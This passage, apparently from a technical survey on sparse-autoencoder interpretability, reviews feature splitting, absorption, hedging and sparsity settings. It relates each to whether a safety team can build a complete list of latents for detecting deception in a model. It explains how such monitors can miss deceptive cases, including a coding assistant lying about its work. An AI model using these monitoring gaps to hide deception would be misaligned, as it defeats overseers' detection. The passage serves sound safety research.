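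Templeton and colleagues saw splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet too. Their dictionary of 1 million latents has one latent for San Francisco, the one with 4 million has two, and the one with 34 million has eleven. The two larger dictionaries also have latents for earthquakes, but the smallest has no related latent that could have split into them.

One can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the smaller dictionary already had a relevant latent firing on the text where a new latent fires. It had none for earthquakes, so the larger dictionary clearly increases coverage by adding something that was missing. For San Francisco, the smaller dictionary already had a relevant latent, and the larger one describes the same text in finer detail. This increases coverage only if the model itself has separate features for the city's various places.

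Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in clusters of similar ones, and that a smaller dictionary covers each cluster with fewer, less specific latents. If so, a small dictionary would summarise the full list, and its exact size would not matter much. A safety team could find the latents about deception in the summary and examine only those in more detail. However, the same researchers noticed that latents can merge as well as split as the dictionary grows, so they do not form a neat tree.

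### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any width gives the true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit divides into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

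In their first method, stitching, Leask and colleagues add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure whether the smaller one then rebuilds activations better or worse. Suppose an activation has a component of strength 1. If the small dictionary has no latent for it, the squared error from that component is 1, and adding a latent that supplies 0.9 of it cuts the error to 0.01. But if the small dictionary already supplies 0.9, the added latent brings the total to 1.8, and the error rises from 0.01 to 0.64. They call latents that reduce the error by adding missing information novel latents, and those that increase it by repeating what is already there reconstruction latents.

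Testing every combination of latents this way would take too much computation, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, or below 0.4 for the Gemma dictionaries. They chose these cut-offs after seeing how similarity related to the change in error, so the sorting is approximate.

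By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary are novel compared with the smallest. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 on inputs where this latent is inactive to 3.29 where it is active. The larger dictionary's error rises about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Overall, the larger dictionary's error is about 18% lower than the smaller one's. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

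Adding the reconstruction latents directly would duplicate information already in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues instead grouped them with the similar latents in that dictionary and, one group at a time, replaced the smaller dictionary's latents with the larger one's. They expanded the dictionary from 768 latents to 12,288 in four steps, each time adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. Adding novel latents raised L0, and the swaps lowered it again. Much of a wider dictionary therefore represents the same content as the smaller one, using more latents in total but fewer at a time.

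At each of these steps, the smaller dictionary lacked something that the larger one had, so a large part of the error in small dictionaries comes from missing content, not only from overly coarse descriptions. This does not prove that every dictionary must be incomplete, however wide it is, and Leask and colleagues note that they did not study dictionaries as large as those for Claude.

### Taking latents apart

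Some reconstruction latents each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain how this can happen using an imaginary model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. Because SAE training rewards using few active latents, it favours the nine combinations, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

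Latents that stand for combinations of features would be a serious problem for a list of deception latents, because the list could keep growing long after there was nothing new to find. Suppose a model has ten features for kinds of lie and twenty for settings, such as courtrooms and marriages. Those 30 features make 200 pairs of a lie and a setting, and a wide enough dictionary could have a latent for every pair, all of them about deception.

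To see whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, instead of on a language model's activations. This meta-SAE, as they call it, has 2,304 latents and describes each direction using about four of them. For example, it breaks down the latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

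The parts seem to carry meaning. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, while guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The parts also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary about the same size as the meta-SAE. When the researchers replaced each part with its nearest match from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. So the latents in a large dictionary seem to be made mostly of pieces that a small dictionary already has.

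The Einstein latent is largely, but perhaps not entirely, made up of parts it shares with other latents. The meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and some of the rest may be specific to Einstein. The experiment is therefore better evidence that latents share parts than that a latent consists only of those parts.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a complete set of atomic units. Small dictionaries miss some units, large ones contain combinations of units, and each increase in width adds both new content and new combinations. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and they advise trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task. When they used a single latent to predict known properties of text, such as the sentiment of a review, the best width varied from one dataset to another, so a wider dictionary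 may not have a better single latent for a given concept.

They trained all eight GPT-2 dictionaries with the same sparsity penalty. As the width grew 128-fold, L0 hardly changed, going from 35 in the smallest dictionary to 44 in the largest.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, a preprint from October 2026, defend the idea of a fixed set of basic features. (Kenny Peng also led the position paper on what SAEs are good for.) Their theory starts from a postulate about the vector $f(x)$ with which a model represents an input $x$:

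$$f(x) = A\,z(x).$$

The matrix $A$ has $M$ columns, one direction of length 1 for each feature. The vector $z(x)$ holds the strengths of the features, none of which is negative and at most $K$ of which are above zero. $M$ can be much larger than the number of entries in $f(x)$. They also assume that, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

$$\|A v\| \ge \gamma \|v\|$$

for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This ensures that the strengths can be worked out from the activation. If two different sets of strengths $z$ and $z'$ gave the same activation, then $v = z - z'$ would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $Av$ would be zero, which the assumption forbids. The postulate is stronger than the usual picture of activations as sparse sums, because it requires exact equality and one limit $K$ for every input.

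Peng and colleagues' first theorem gives conditions under which a dictionary is unique. Suppose that every set of $K$ features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Then any dictionary that meets the same conditions and describes every activation exactly cannot use fewer than $K$ active units per input. If it has fewer than $M$ units in total, it uses at least $2K$ active units on some inputs. If it has exactly $M$ units and never uses more than $K$ at once, it is the original dictionary, perhaps in a different order. They call the features in the original dictionary atomic.

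This result differs from the example of the blue square, where nine combined units needed fewer active units than six basic ones, because the two make different assumptions about strengths. If blue and square always have the same strength, one combined direction can rebuild every blue square. But if their strengths vary separately, a pale but perfect square and a vivid but lopsided one have activations that point in different directions, and one combined latent cannot rebuild both exactly. The example also breaks the theorem's assumption in another way, since no shape is both blue and red. So whether combined latents persist in wide dictionaries depends partly on how freely a model's features vary. The theorem does not establish how freely they vary, or that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who finds the conclusion implausible could take it as a reason to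 reject the postulate.

Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature and only approximate the activations. A second theorem, which the researchers call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and number the features from the most frequent to the least. The total frequency of everything that doesn't fit in a dictionary of width $m$ is

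$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j .$$

Suppose the dictionary allows $K$ active latents per input, and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Then it has a latent that closely matches feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so features qualify in order of frequency, and a feature that qualifies at one width also qualifies at every greater width.

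The proof compares groups of features. Suppose some inputs combine deception, finance and email, and the dictionary rebuilds all of these inputs accurately, however strong each feature is. Then one fixed group of three latents must span nearly the same directions as the three features. The same holds for inputs that combine deception, cooking and telephones. The two groups of features share only deception, so the two groups of latents must share exactly one latent, and that latent matches deception. The proof requires every feature to appear sometimes without each of the others, because it could not separate deception from a feature that always came with it.

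The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the $i$th feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed features grows like $\sqrt{m}$, which for 131,072 latents is about 360 times an unknown constant. If the frequency is proportional to $1/i$, as in Zipf's law, $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $\ln(M/m)$. When the model has ten times as many features as the dictionary has latents, $T(m)$ is about 2.3 times the frequency of the most common feature. Since $C$ is greater than 1, the theorem then guarantees no features. Peng and colleagues call their guarantees fairly weak and report that SAEs recover far more features in simulations, so the support for the theory comes from experiments.

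### Testing the theory at nine widths

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million pieces of text. Each dictionary is twice as large as the last, from 512 latents to 131,072. They raised the number of active latents from 32 in the small dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

If the theory is right, many of the latents in a small dictionary should also appear in every larger one. The researchers counted a latent as persistent if every larger dictionary had a match for it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. No latent could be the match for two others. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted through all five larger dictionaries. More frequent latents were generally more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

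A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a narrow latent could count as a match for the broad one it replaced. Somebody compiling a list needs to know more about whether the matched latents fire on the same text. When the researchers compared latents by how closely their firing strengths correlated across the training text, 59.7% persisted for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. For Gemini that is somewhat lower, but still a majority.

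Directions from wider dictionaries persisted less often. At width 32,768, only 48.5% of the Gemini directions and 38.9% of the Nemotron directions persisted, although they had to be matched in only two larger dictionaries. Some of this loss is unrelated to width, since two Gemini dictionaries of this size that differed only in their random seed shared 54.5% of their directions. The extra latents in a wide dictionary mostly represent rarer things and are the least stable. One would also expect to find an unusual form of deception among them.

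The researchers also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as some built from Wikipedia and some without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of collections. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the figure was usually close to zero and never above 15%. So similar training text does not fully explain the overlap between dictionaries.

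### The latent for the letter "a"

On the usual account of splitting, specific latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues predict that the general latent will eventually return. A third theorem extends the recovery principle to families in which a general "parent" feature is active whenever one of its specific "children" is. If the family is frequent enough and the dictionary is large enough, the parent and each child get their own latent.

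They explain the steps in between with a family of three features, for pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has only one latent for the family, the best option is a mixture that fires on every pet. With two latents, the best option is one for "pet plus dog" and one for "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, the dictionary can have separate latents for pets, dogs and cats, so a general pet latent returns.

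The researchers looked for this pattern by testing whether a single latent could detect a word's first one or two letters, a city's country or continent, or a species' place in biological classification. On average, detection at every level was best at one of the two largest widths. In the Gemini dictionaries, the dip in the middle appears for words beginning with "a". For each beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the general "a" latent fires.

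| Width | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, the general latent misses about three-quarters of the words that begin with "ab". A separate latent for "ab" fires on 87% of them, and its direction is approximately a mixture of 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a". The dictionary still contains the first-letter information, but no single latent fires on all the words that begin with "a". Absorption is the name for this failure of a general latent to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. At width 131,072, the general latent fires on nearly all the words again, alongside separate latents for the four beginnings.

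The mixtures are calculated using the latents of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atomic features. The largest dictionary therefore looks free of mixtures by construction, which is not evidence that it is. The figures in the table do not depend on this choice, and neither does a comparison of the latents that best detect an initial "a". The median similarity between their directions was 0.144 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at width 131,072. Latents that all contained a share of "a" would point in similar directions, so the drop suggests that the shared part has moved into its own latent.

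The limit on active latents, rather than width, may be the main cause of the dip. The small dictionaries allowed 32 or 64 active latents per text, and the two largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues retrained the dictionaries of width 512, 4,096 and 32,768 with 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They did not retrain the dictionary of width 2,048 in the table. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. A latent for "ab" that includes a share of "a" leaves room for another active latent, which matters more when the limit is 32 than when it is 128.

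This offers a different reading of the earlier results. Leask and colleagues found combined latents in dictionaries whose L0 stayed close to 40 at every width, and Peng and colleagues would expect combined latents under that condition. Peng and colleagues make the same argument about Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude, suggesting that the sparsity penalty was too strong and that the latents for places in San Francisco are mixtures that share a San Francisco component. Testing this would require retraining those dictionaries.

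But at width 4,096, raising the limit on active latents from 32 to 128 reduced the share of persistent directions from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. The best limit seems to rise with the width, but nobody knows what it is for a real model. The theory assumes that the SAE uses the right $K$, although the simulations suggest that $K$ need not be exact. An investigator who finds no general latent for deception could therefore try both a wider dictionary and one of the same width with a higher limit.

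### From spellings to deception

All these experiments used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. A safety team would study a model that writes text and need to follow its activations from token to token. Peng and colleagues call this a natural next step. Leask and colleagues studied models that write text, so the disagreement may partly reflect a difference between the two kinds of model.

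The concepts were also much easier than deception, because every word has a first letter, every city is in a country, and nobody disputes the labels. Even so, for the test on cities, the researchers had to embed questions such as "what continent is [city] in". Without the question, no single latent in a dictionary of any width could reliably detect the continent, though the embedding model presumably encodes where large cities are. A latent for deception might likewise respond only in certain contexts, and an investigator can't know in advance which ones.

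The theorem about parents and children also assumes that each child accounts for at least a fixed share of the parent's occurrences, and the guarantee weakens as that share shrinks. Dogs and cats easily meet this condition. But if the parent is deception in general and the child is the model deceiving its own user, the child's share may be tiny in ordinary text. A wide dictionary could then recover a latent for deception in general but none for the case that worries the safety team.

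The two accounts predict different changes to a list of deception latents as the dictionary grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator finds 6 at width 16,384 and 40 at width 131,072. Both accounts allow for an increase like this, so the investigator would have to follow the original six to tell the accounts apart. If Peng and colleagues are right, the more frequent ones should still be there, including any general latent for deception, though it might be missing at some width in between. Most of the additional latents should stand for rarer kinds of deception, and the general latent should fire along with them. If the pattern that Leask and colleagues found continues, the general latent might disappear and never return. Many of the 40 should be combinations such as "lying in court", and a meta-SAE should break them down into parts that the smaller dictionary already had.

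A fair test would have to raise the number of active latents along with the width, since Peng and colleagues attribute the combinations to too low a limit on that number. Neither team tried this with deception. Even if the result supported the atomic theory, it would not show that the list was complete. Under that theory, features appear in order of frequency, so the list might stop changing over several widths just because the next form of deception was too rare for any of the dictionaries tried so far to include.

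## Gaps in general latents: absorption and hedging

At width 2,048, absorption kept the latent for "a" from firing on most words starting with "ab". It could also keep a general latent for deception from firing on one kind of deceptive text. This gap is easy to overlook because every text the latent does fire on fits its label.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this fault in *A is for Absorption* and distinguished it from ordinary splitting. Their examples come from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary, a latent fires on tokens that begin with a capital L and another on tokens that begin with a lowercase l. This splitting does little harm because both latents are easy to recognise and together they cover the concept. In another dictionary, a latent fires on most tokens that begin with "s" but not on "short", where a latent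 for variants of that word fires instead. This is absorption, and someone who labelled the main latent "starts with S" would have no reason to suspect an exception.

### Why training produces the gap

Suppose a model has two features with perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, both of length 1. The parent feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs. The child feature occurs on another 5%, always together with the parent. Each has strength 1 when present. An SAE with two latents can rebuild these inputs perfectly in two ways:

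| Input | Share of inputs | Strengths without absorption | Strengths with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Parent alone, $w_1$ | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both, $w_1 + w_2$ | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Without absorption, the two latents' decoder directions are $w_1$ and $w_2$. With absorption, the second latent's decoder direction is $w_1 + w_2$, so it can reconstruct inputs with both features by itself. The first latent's encoder weights become $w_1 - w_2$, so it outputs 1 when only the parent feature is present and 0 when both features are.

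The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so training chooses between them by sparsity. The L1 penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its decoder direction, and $w_1 + w_2$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. The average penalties are

$$\text{without absorption: } 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30,$$

$$\text{with absorption: } 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.271.$$

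Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, and training can reach it gradually. If the second decoder direction is $w_2 + \delta w_1$ and the first encoder is $w_1 - \delta w_2$, the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The penalty on inputs with both features is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The proof by Chanin and colleagues leaves out the length of the decoder direction and therefore gives a larger drop in the penalty, from 0.30 to 0.25, but the conclusion is the same.

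Other ways of imposing sparsity create the same incentive. A JumpReLU penalty counts active latents, and absorption lowers their average number from 0.30 to 0.25. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that absorption frees one of the $K$ places for another latent whenever both features occur. The extra place doesn't help if $K$ is already large enough for every feature present, which fits the fact that Peng and colleagues' dip disappears at the higher limit.

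In the example, the parent feature is present in 25% of cases and its latent fires in 20%, so the latent's recall is 80%. It never fires when the feature is absent, and it misses only the cases where the child is present. If the child were a hundred times rarer, the parent latent's recall would be about 99.8%, and it would pass most tests of its accuracy while still missing every instance of the child.

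Chanin and colleagues tested the argument by training small SAEs on artificial activations with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, at the same rates as in the example, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for those two and recovered the other two. They also found absorption in a TopK variant with 12 features and two active latents per input on average. But inputs in that experiment had 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the SAE could use, so the result does not show what happens when $K$ is large enough.

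The parent latent sometimes fires weakly rather than not at all. When the researchers let the parent feature's strength vary, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on some inputs with both features, and did not fire when that strength was 0.75. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. A monitor that raises an alarm only above some strength could miss these weak activations too.

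### Measuring absorption with first letters

Finding absorption in a real model requires knowing when a latent should have fired, so Chanin and colleagues used a task where the answer is always known, identifying a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words followed by their first letters, then a new word, and took the activations at the new word's token. They trained a probe for each letter and picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe.

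No dictionary's latents matched the probes. The main latent for "s" had an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of correct cases that make it fire) on a scale from 0 to 1. This latent did not fire on "short". Another latent fired instead, and its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the probe for "s", about a fifth of the main latent's. Because it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

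To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the other letters. The latent for "short" had by far the largest effect. This effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe. So the model still relied on the "starts with S" direction for this word, even though the latent with that label did not activate.

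To count such cases automatically, they use the following procedure:

1. Find the latents that together track the letter, adding another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step allows for ordinary splitting.
2. Collect the tokens on which all these latents are at zero but the probe gives the right answer.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each active latent on those tokens.
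4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a similarity to the probe above 0.025 and leads the next latent's effect by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly classifies as having the letter. The rate probably underestimates the problem because it excludes cases where several latents share the parent's direction and cases where the main latent fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17, because by about layer 18 the model has moved the letter information to another token.

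The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate was higher with about 65,000 latents than with about 16,000, and higher when L0 was low. It showed no clear trend across layers. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs for smaller models from Meta and Alibaba, and concluded that changing width and sparsity was unlikely to remove it.

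Sparsity also affected the type of error. In dictionaries with low L0, letter latents tended to have few false positives but miss many cases, while a higher L0 reduced the misses and increased the false positives. An L0 of about 30 to 50 balanced these errors best for most letters, but the lowest L0 worked best for a rare letter such as "z". A setting that suits common concepts may therefore be wrong for a rare one.

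### Hedging in a dictionary that is too narrow

Narrower dictionaries had less absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that narrow dictionaries have a different fault, called hedging. When two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent's direction becomes a mixture of the two.

The same pair of features illustrates this if the SAE has only one latent. Suppose its encoder and decoder both use a direction $d$ of length 1. The squared error on an input is then

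$$\|x\|^2 - (d \cdot x)^2 .$$

If $d$ is exactly the parent's direction, the error is 0 when the parent occurs alone and 1 when both features occur, for an average of 0.05. If $d$ contains about 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent, the error rises to 0.05 when the parent occurs alone but falls to 0.55 when both occur. The average falls to about 0.038, so the mixture reconstructs better. In the researchers' experiment with these frequencies, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. Raising the L1 penalty did not help, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as a pure one.

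Hedging can occur when two features are correlated but only one has its own latent, even if neither feature implies the other. If the features tend to occur together, that latent includes a positive component of the other feature, unless the sparsity penalty is strong enough to prevent it. If they tend to occur apart, the latent includes a negative component, which the penalty does not prevent.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
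|---|---|---|
| Source of the incentive | Fewer or weaker activations | Lower reconstruction error |
| Which features have latents | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only, or nearly only, with the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Usual effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared it with a copy trained equally long without the extra latents. If the old latents' directions had included parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the features had their own latents. In one test with a single added latent, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking style sheets and other files. Hedging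 was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but it was above zero at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536.

### Choosing L0

The number of active latents (L0) also determines whether the directions are correct. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low mixes correlated features. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice, lowering it for a simpler description or raising it for a more accurate reconstruction.

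Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial activations from 50 features, with 11 present on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At 18, it recovered many of them and mixed others. At 5, every latent was a mixture. They then built a dictionary with the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed dictionary. Training to reduce the error therefore leads away from the correct directions, and they prove that this happens even if training starts from those directions.

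Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error at each L0 and preferring the design with the lowest curve. If their L0 were too low, this method would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Raising L0 late in training does not fully fix the problem. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and rose to the correct value of 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, while one that started at 20 and fell to 11 recovered the features.

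The correct L0 is unknown for real models, so the two researchers propose an indirect way to estimate it. They take the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, which mixing should raise, and look for the L0 that makes it smallest. In the artificial data, that L0 was the true one. In Gemma 2 2B, it coincided with the L0 at which small sets of latents best predicted known properties of text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low, which would make both mixed directions and absorption more likely in those SAEs.

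### What this does to a list of deception latents

A hypothetical model might have one feature for deception and another for messages about frozen bank accounts. In ordinary text, people quote such messages mostly as examples of fraud, so the second feature nearly always occurs with the first. A dictionary could then have a latent that fires on these messages and whose direction includes part of the deception feature's direction. The general deception latent would then fire weakly or not at all on them.

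An investigator who searched the labels would find the general latent but miss the specific one, whose label would probably mention banks, passwords and urgency. Relabelling the general latent would not fix this. To cover this kind of fraud completely, the list would also need the specific latent, and other kinds of deception might need their own latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues warn that describing a behaviour may take many more latents than expected. They give deception as one example of where people need a latent to catch every case.

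The behaviour would also be harder to remove. If the investigator clamped the general latent to zero, the specific latent would still supply the deception direction in messages about bank accounts. Clamping the specific latent would remove the deception, but also everything else that latent represents about those messages. In the first-letter experiments, the researchers tried to change the model's answer by setting one letter's latent to zero and activating another's. This worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. That is what we would expect if some tokens get their letter from an absorbing latent, but the researchers did not trace each failure to absorption.

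Finding the missing latents by direction alone would be difficult. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so about 1,900 of 16,384 random directions would exceed a similarity of 0.025 to a given probe. Chanin and colleagues use that cut-off only to avoid unnecessary interventions, and then identify the absorbing latent by intervening. To do the same for deception, an investigator would need a probe that recognises the missed cases and a way to measure deceptive output on them, and might have neither if they had never thought of fraudulent bank messages.

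Hedging and a low L0 would cause a different problem by mixing correlated features into the same latent. Text about deception often concerns crime or betrayal and is seldom computer code, so a deception latent might contain a positive component of the crime feature and a negative component of the code feature. It would then fire too readily on honest reports about crime and too weakly when a coding assistant lied about its work. Nobody has measured these particular mixtures, but the artificial experiments produced similar ones whenever features were correlated.

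### Architectures meant to close the gaps

A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups and requires each group to rebuild the activation alone. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_m \beta_m \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 ,$$

with every weight $\beta_m$ equal to 1 in the standard version. A general latent in a small inner group can no longer leave some cases to a specific latent in an outer group, because the inner group has to rebuild those cases without it. The protection does not extend to a parent and child in the same group. Deception may be too rare to get a place among the first few hundred latents, so it could share a group with some of its own special cases.

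The inner groups are also narrow dictionaries, which makes hedging worse. In their hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues suggest weighting the inner groups less, so that the positive shares from hedging roughly cancel the negative shares from absorption. In artificial data with one parent feature and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect latents. For Gemma 2 2B, they used five groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and reduced the weight by a quarter at each step inward, to about 0.32 for the smallest group. This worked better on most tests than a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE. Absorption remained low, but one test of removing unwanted concepts did better with more weight on the inner groups, and they could not explain why. They show that one set of weights cannot always cancel both faults for every pair of features.

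Jin and colleagues use a penalty instead of nested groups. Their method, C2R, compares how latents fire across a whole batch of inputs. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds a penalty proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2 \big( \|Z_i\| + \|Z_j\| \big).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, set to zero if negative, and $\|Z_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared strengths over the batch. In a batch of 100 inputs with the frequencies from the earlier example, the two norms add up to $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$ without absorption. With full absorption and decoder directions of length 1, they add up to $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$. The sum is therefore smaller without absorption, the reverse of the order under L1. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ widens the difference, since it is 0 for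 the perpendicular directions and 0.5 for the absorbing pair.

The theoretical guarantee concerns the sum of norms and holds only under a condition on the strengths of the two features and the degree of absorption. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained SAEs met this condition. With 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, but they were the only design that reduced the model's performance when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. C2R had the least absorption of the other methods. It also reduced absorption on two models with 8 billion parameters. It added negligible computation because the researchers applied the penalty only every fifth training step. Reconstruction began to worsen when they doubled the penalty's chosen strength.

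The penalty on similar directions could make a list of deception latents less complete. Features for white lies and for fraud may well be distinct but have similar directions, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress such features. The penalty may also be too weak where the absorbing latent contains only a little of the parent. A similarity of 0.12, like that between the latent for "short" and its probe, would give a factor of only about 0.014, and the penalty would apply only if no other latent were closer.

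Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. They assign latents to parents and set a child to zero whenever its parent is at zero:

$$z_i^* = z_i \;\mathbf{1}[\,z_{\text{parent}(i)}^* > 0\,].$$

A child latent can fire only when its assigned parent also fires. During training, the SAE must reconstruct each activation from the first level alone, then from the first two levels, and so on. From time to time, the method moves dead children to parents that fire often or leave large errors. Cao and colleagues say that the resulting SAE does as well as or better than earlier designs on absorption and reconstruction.

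The tree helps only if the child has the right parent. Cao and colleagues found that one latent can fire whenever another does even if their meanings are unrelated. In one of their trees, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active on every token that activated a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat". They therefore also test whether the parent's direction helps to rebuild the child's concept, and the political latent scored poorly. Each latent also has only one parent, which is a further problem for deception. A latent for fraudulent bank messages could be placed under banking instead of deception, and then the tree would not help to make the deception latent fire on those messages.

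None of these papers shows that its method closes the gaps in a latent for deception or a similarly abstract concept. The absorption scores for C2R and the reweighted Matryoshka SAEs come from SAEBench, a public collection of SAE tests that measures absorption using the first letters of words. As in Peng and colleagues' tests, the labels are beyond dispute, while deception is harder to label and may extend over many tokens. A lower absorption rate for letters is a reason to try a new design, but it doesn't estimate how many kinds of deception the design's general latent would miss.

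### Is the dictionary wrong, or the label?

One could also argue that an absorbing dictionary describes the model correctly and that the human label is wrong. In the two-feature example, the reconstruction was perfect with and without absorption. It included the parent's direction whenever it should have, although that direction sometimes came from the child's latent.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports this view by defining a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs on which a latent fires therefore form a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. On this definition, "starts with S, except for short" is as legitimate a concept as "starts with S". The latent has not failed, but we can still measure how far its set differs from the human one.

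This is a reasonable account of the latent, but it doesn't show that the model makes the same exception. The evidence from "short" suggests the model doesn't. When Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues removed the part of the absorbing latent along the ordinary "starts with S" direction, the latent stopped affecting the answer. The model apparently used the same direction to identify the first letter of "short" as it did for other words, so the exception was in the dictionary. The same intervention could be tried on a deception latent, but someone would first have to find a case that the latent missed.

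If the dictionary describes activations accurately, an investigator could add up how much each latent contributes along a deception direction, instead of checking which latents fire. The total would include the contribution from the latent for bank messages, whatever its label. But the investigator would first need to know the deception direction, probably from a probe, and the total would still leave out any kind of deception that the model represents along a different direction.

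## Whether the model holds a fixed list of features to find

The exception for "short" is a fault in the dictionary only if the model has a definite feature that the dictionary represents incorrectly. Similarly, a complete list of deception features is possible only if the model contains a definite set of them. One way to test this is to train the same SAE twice, changing only the random starting weights. If the model has a definite set of features, both runs should find mostly the same ones.

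### Training the same dictionary twice

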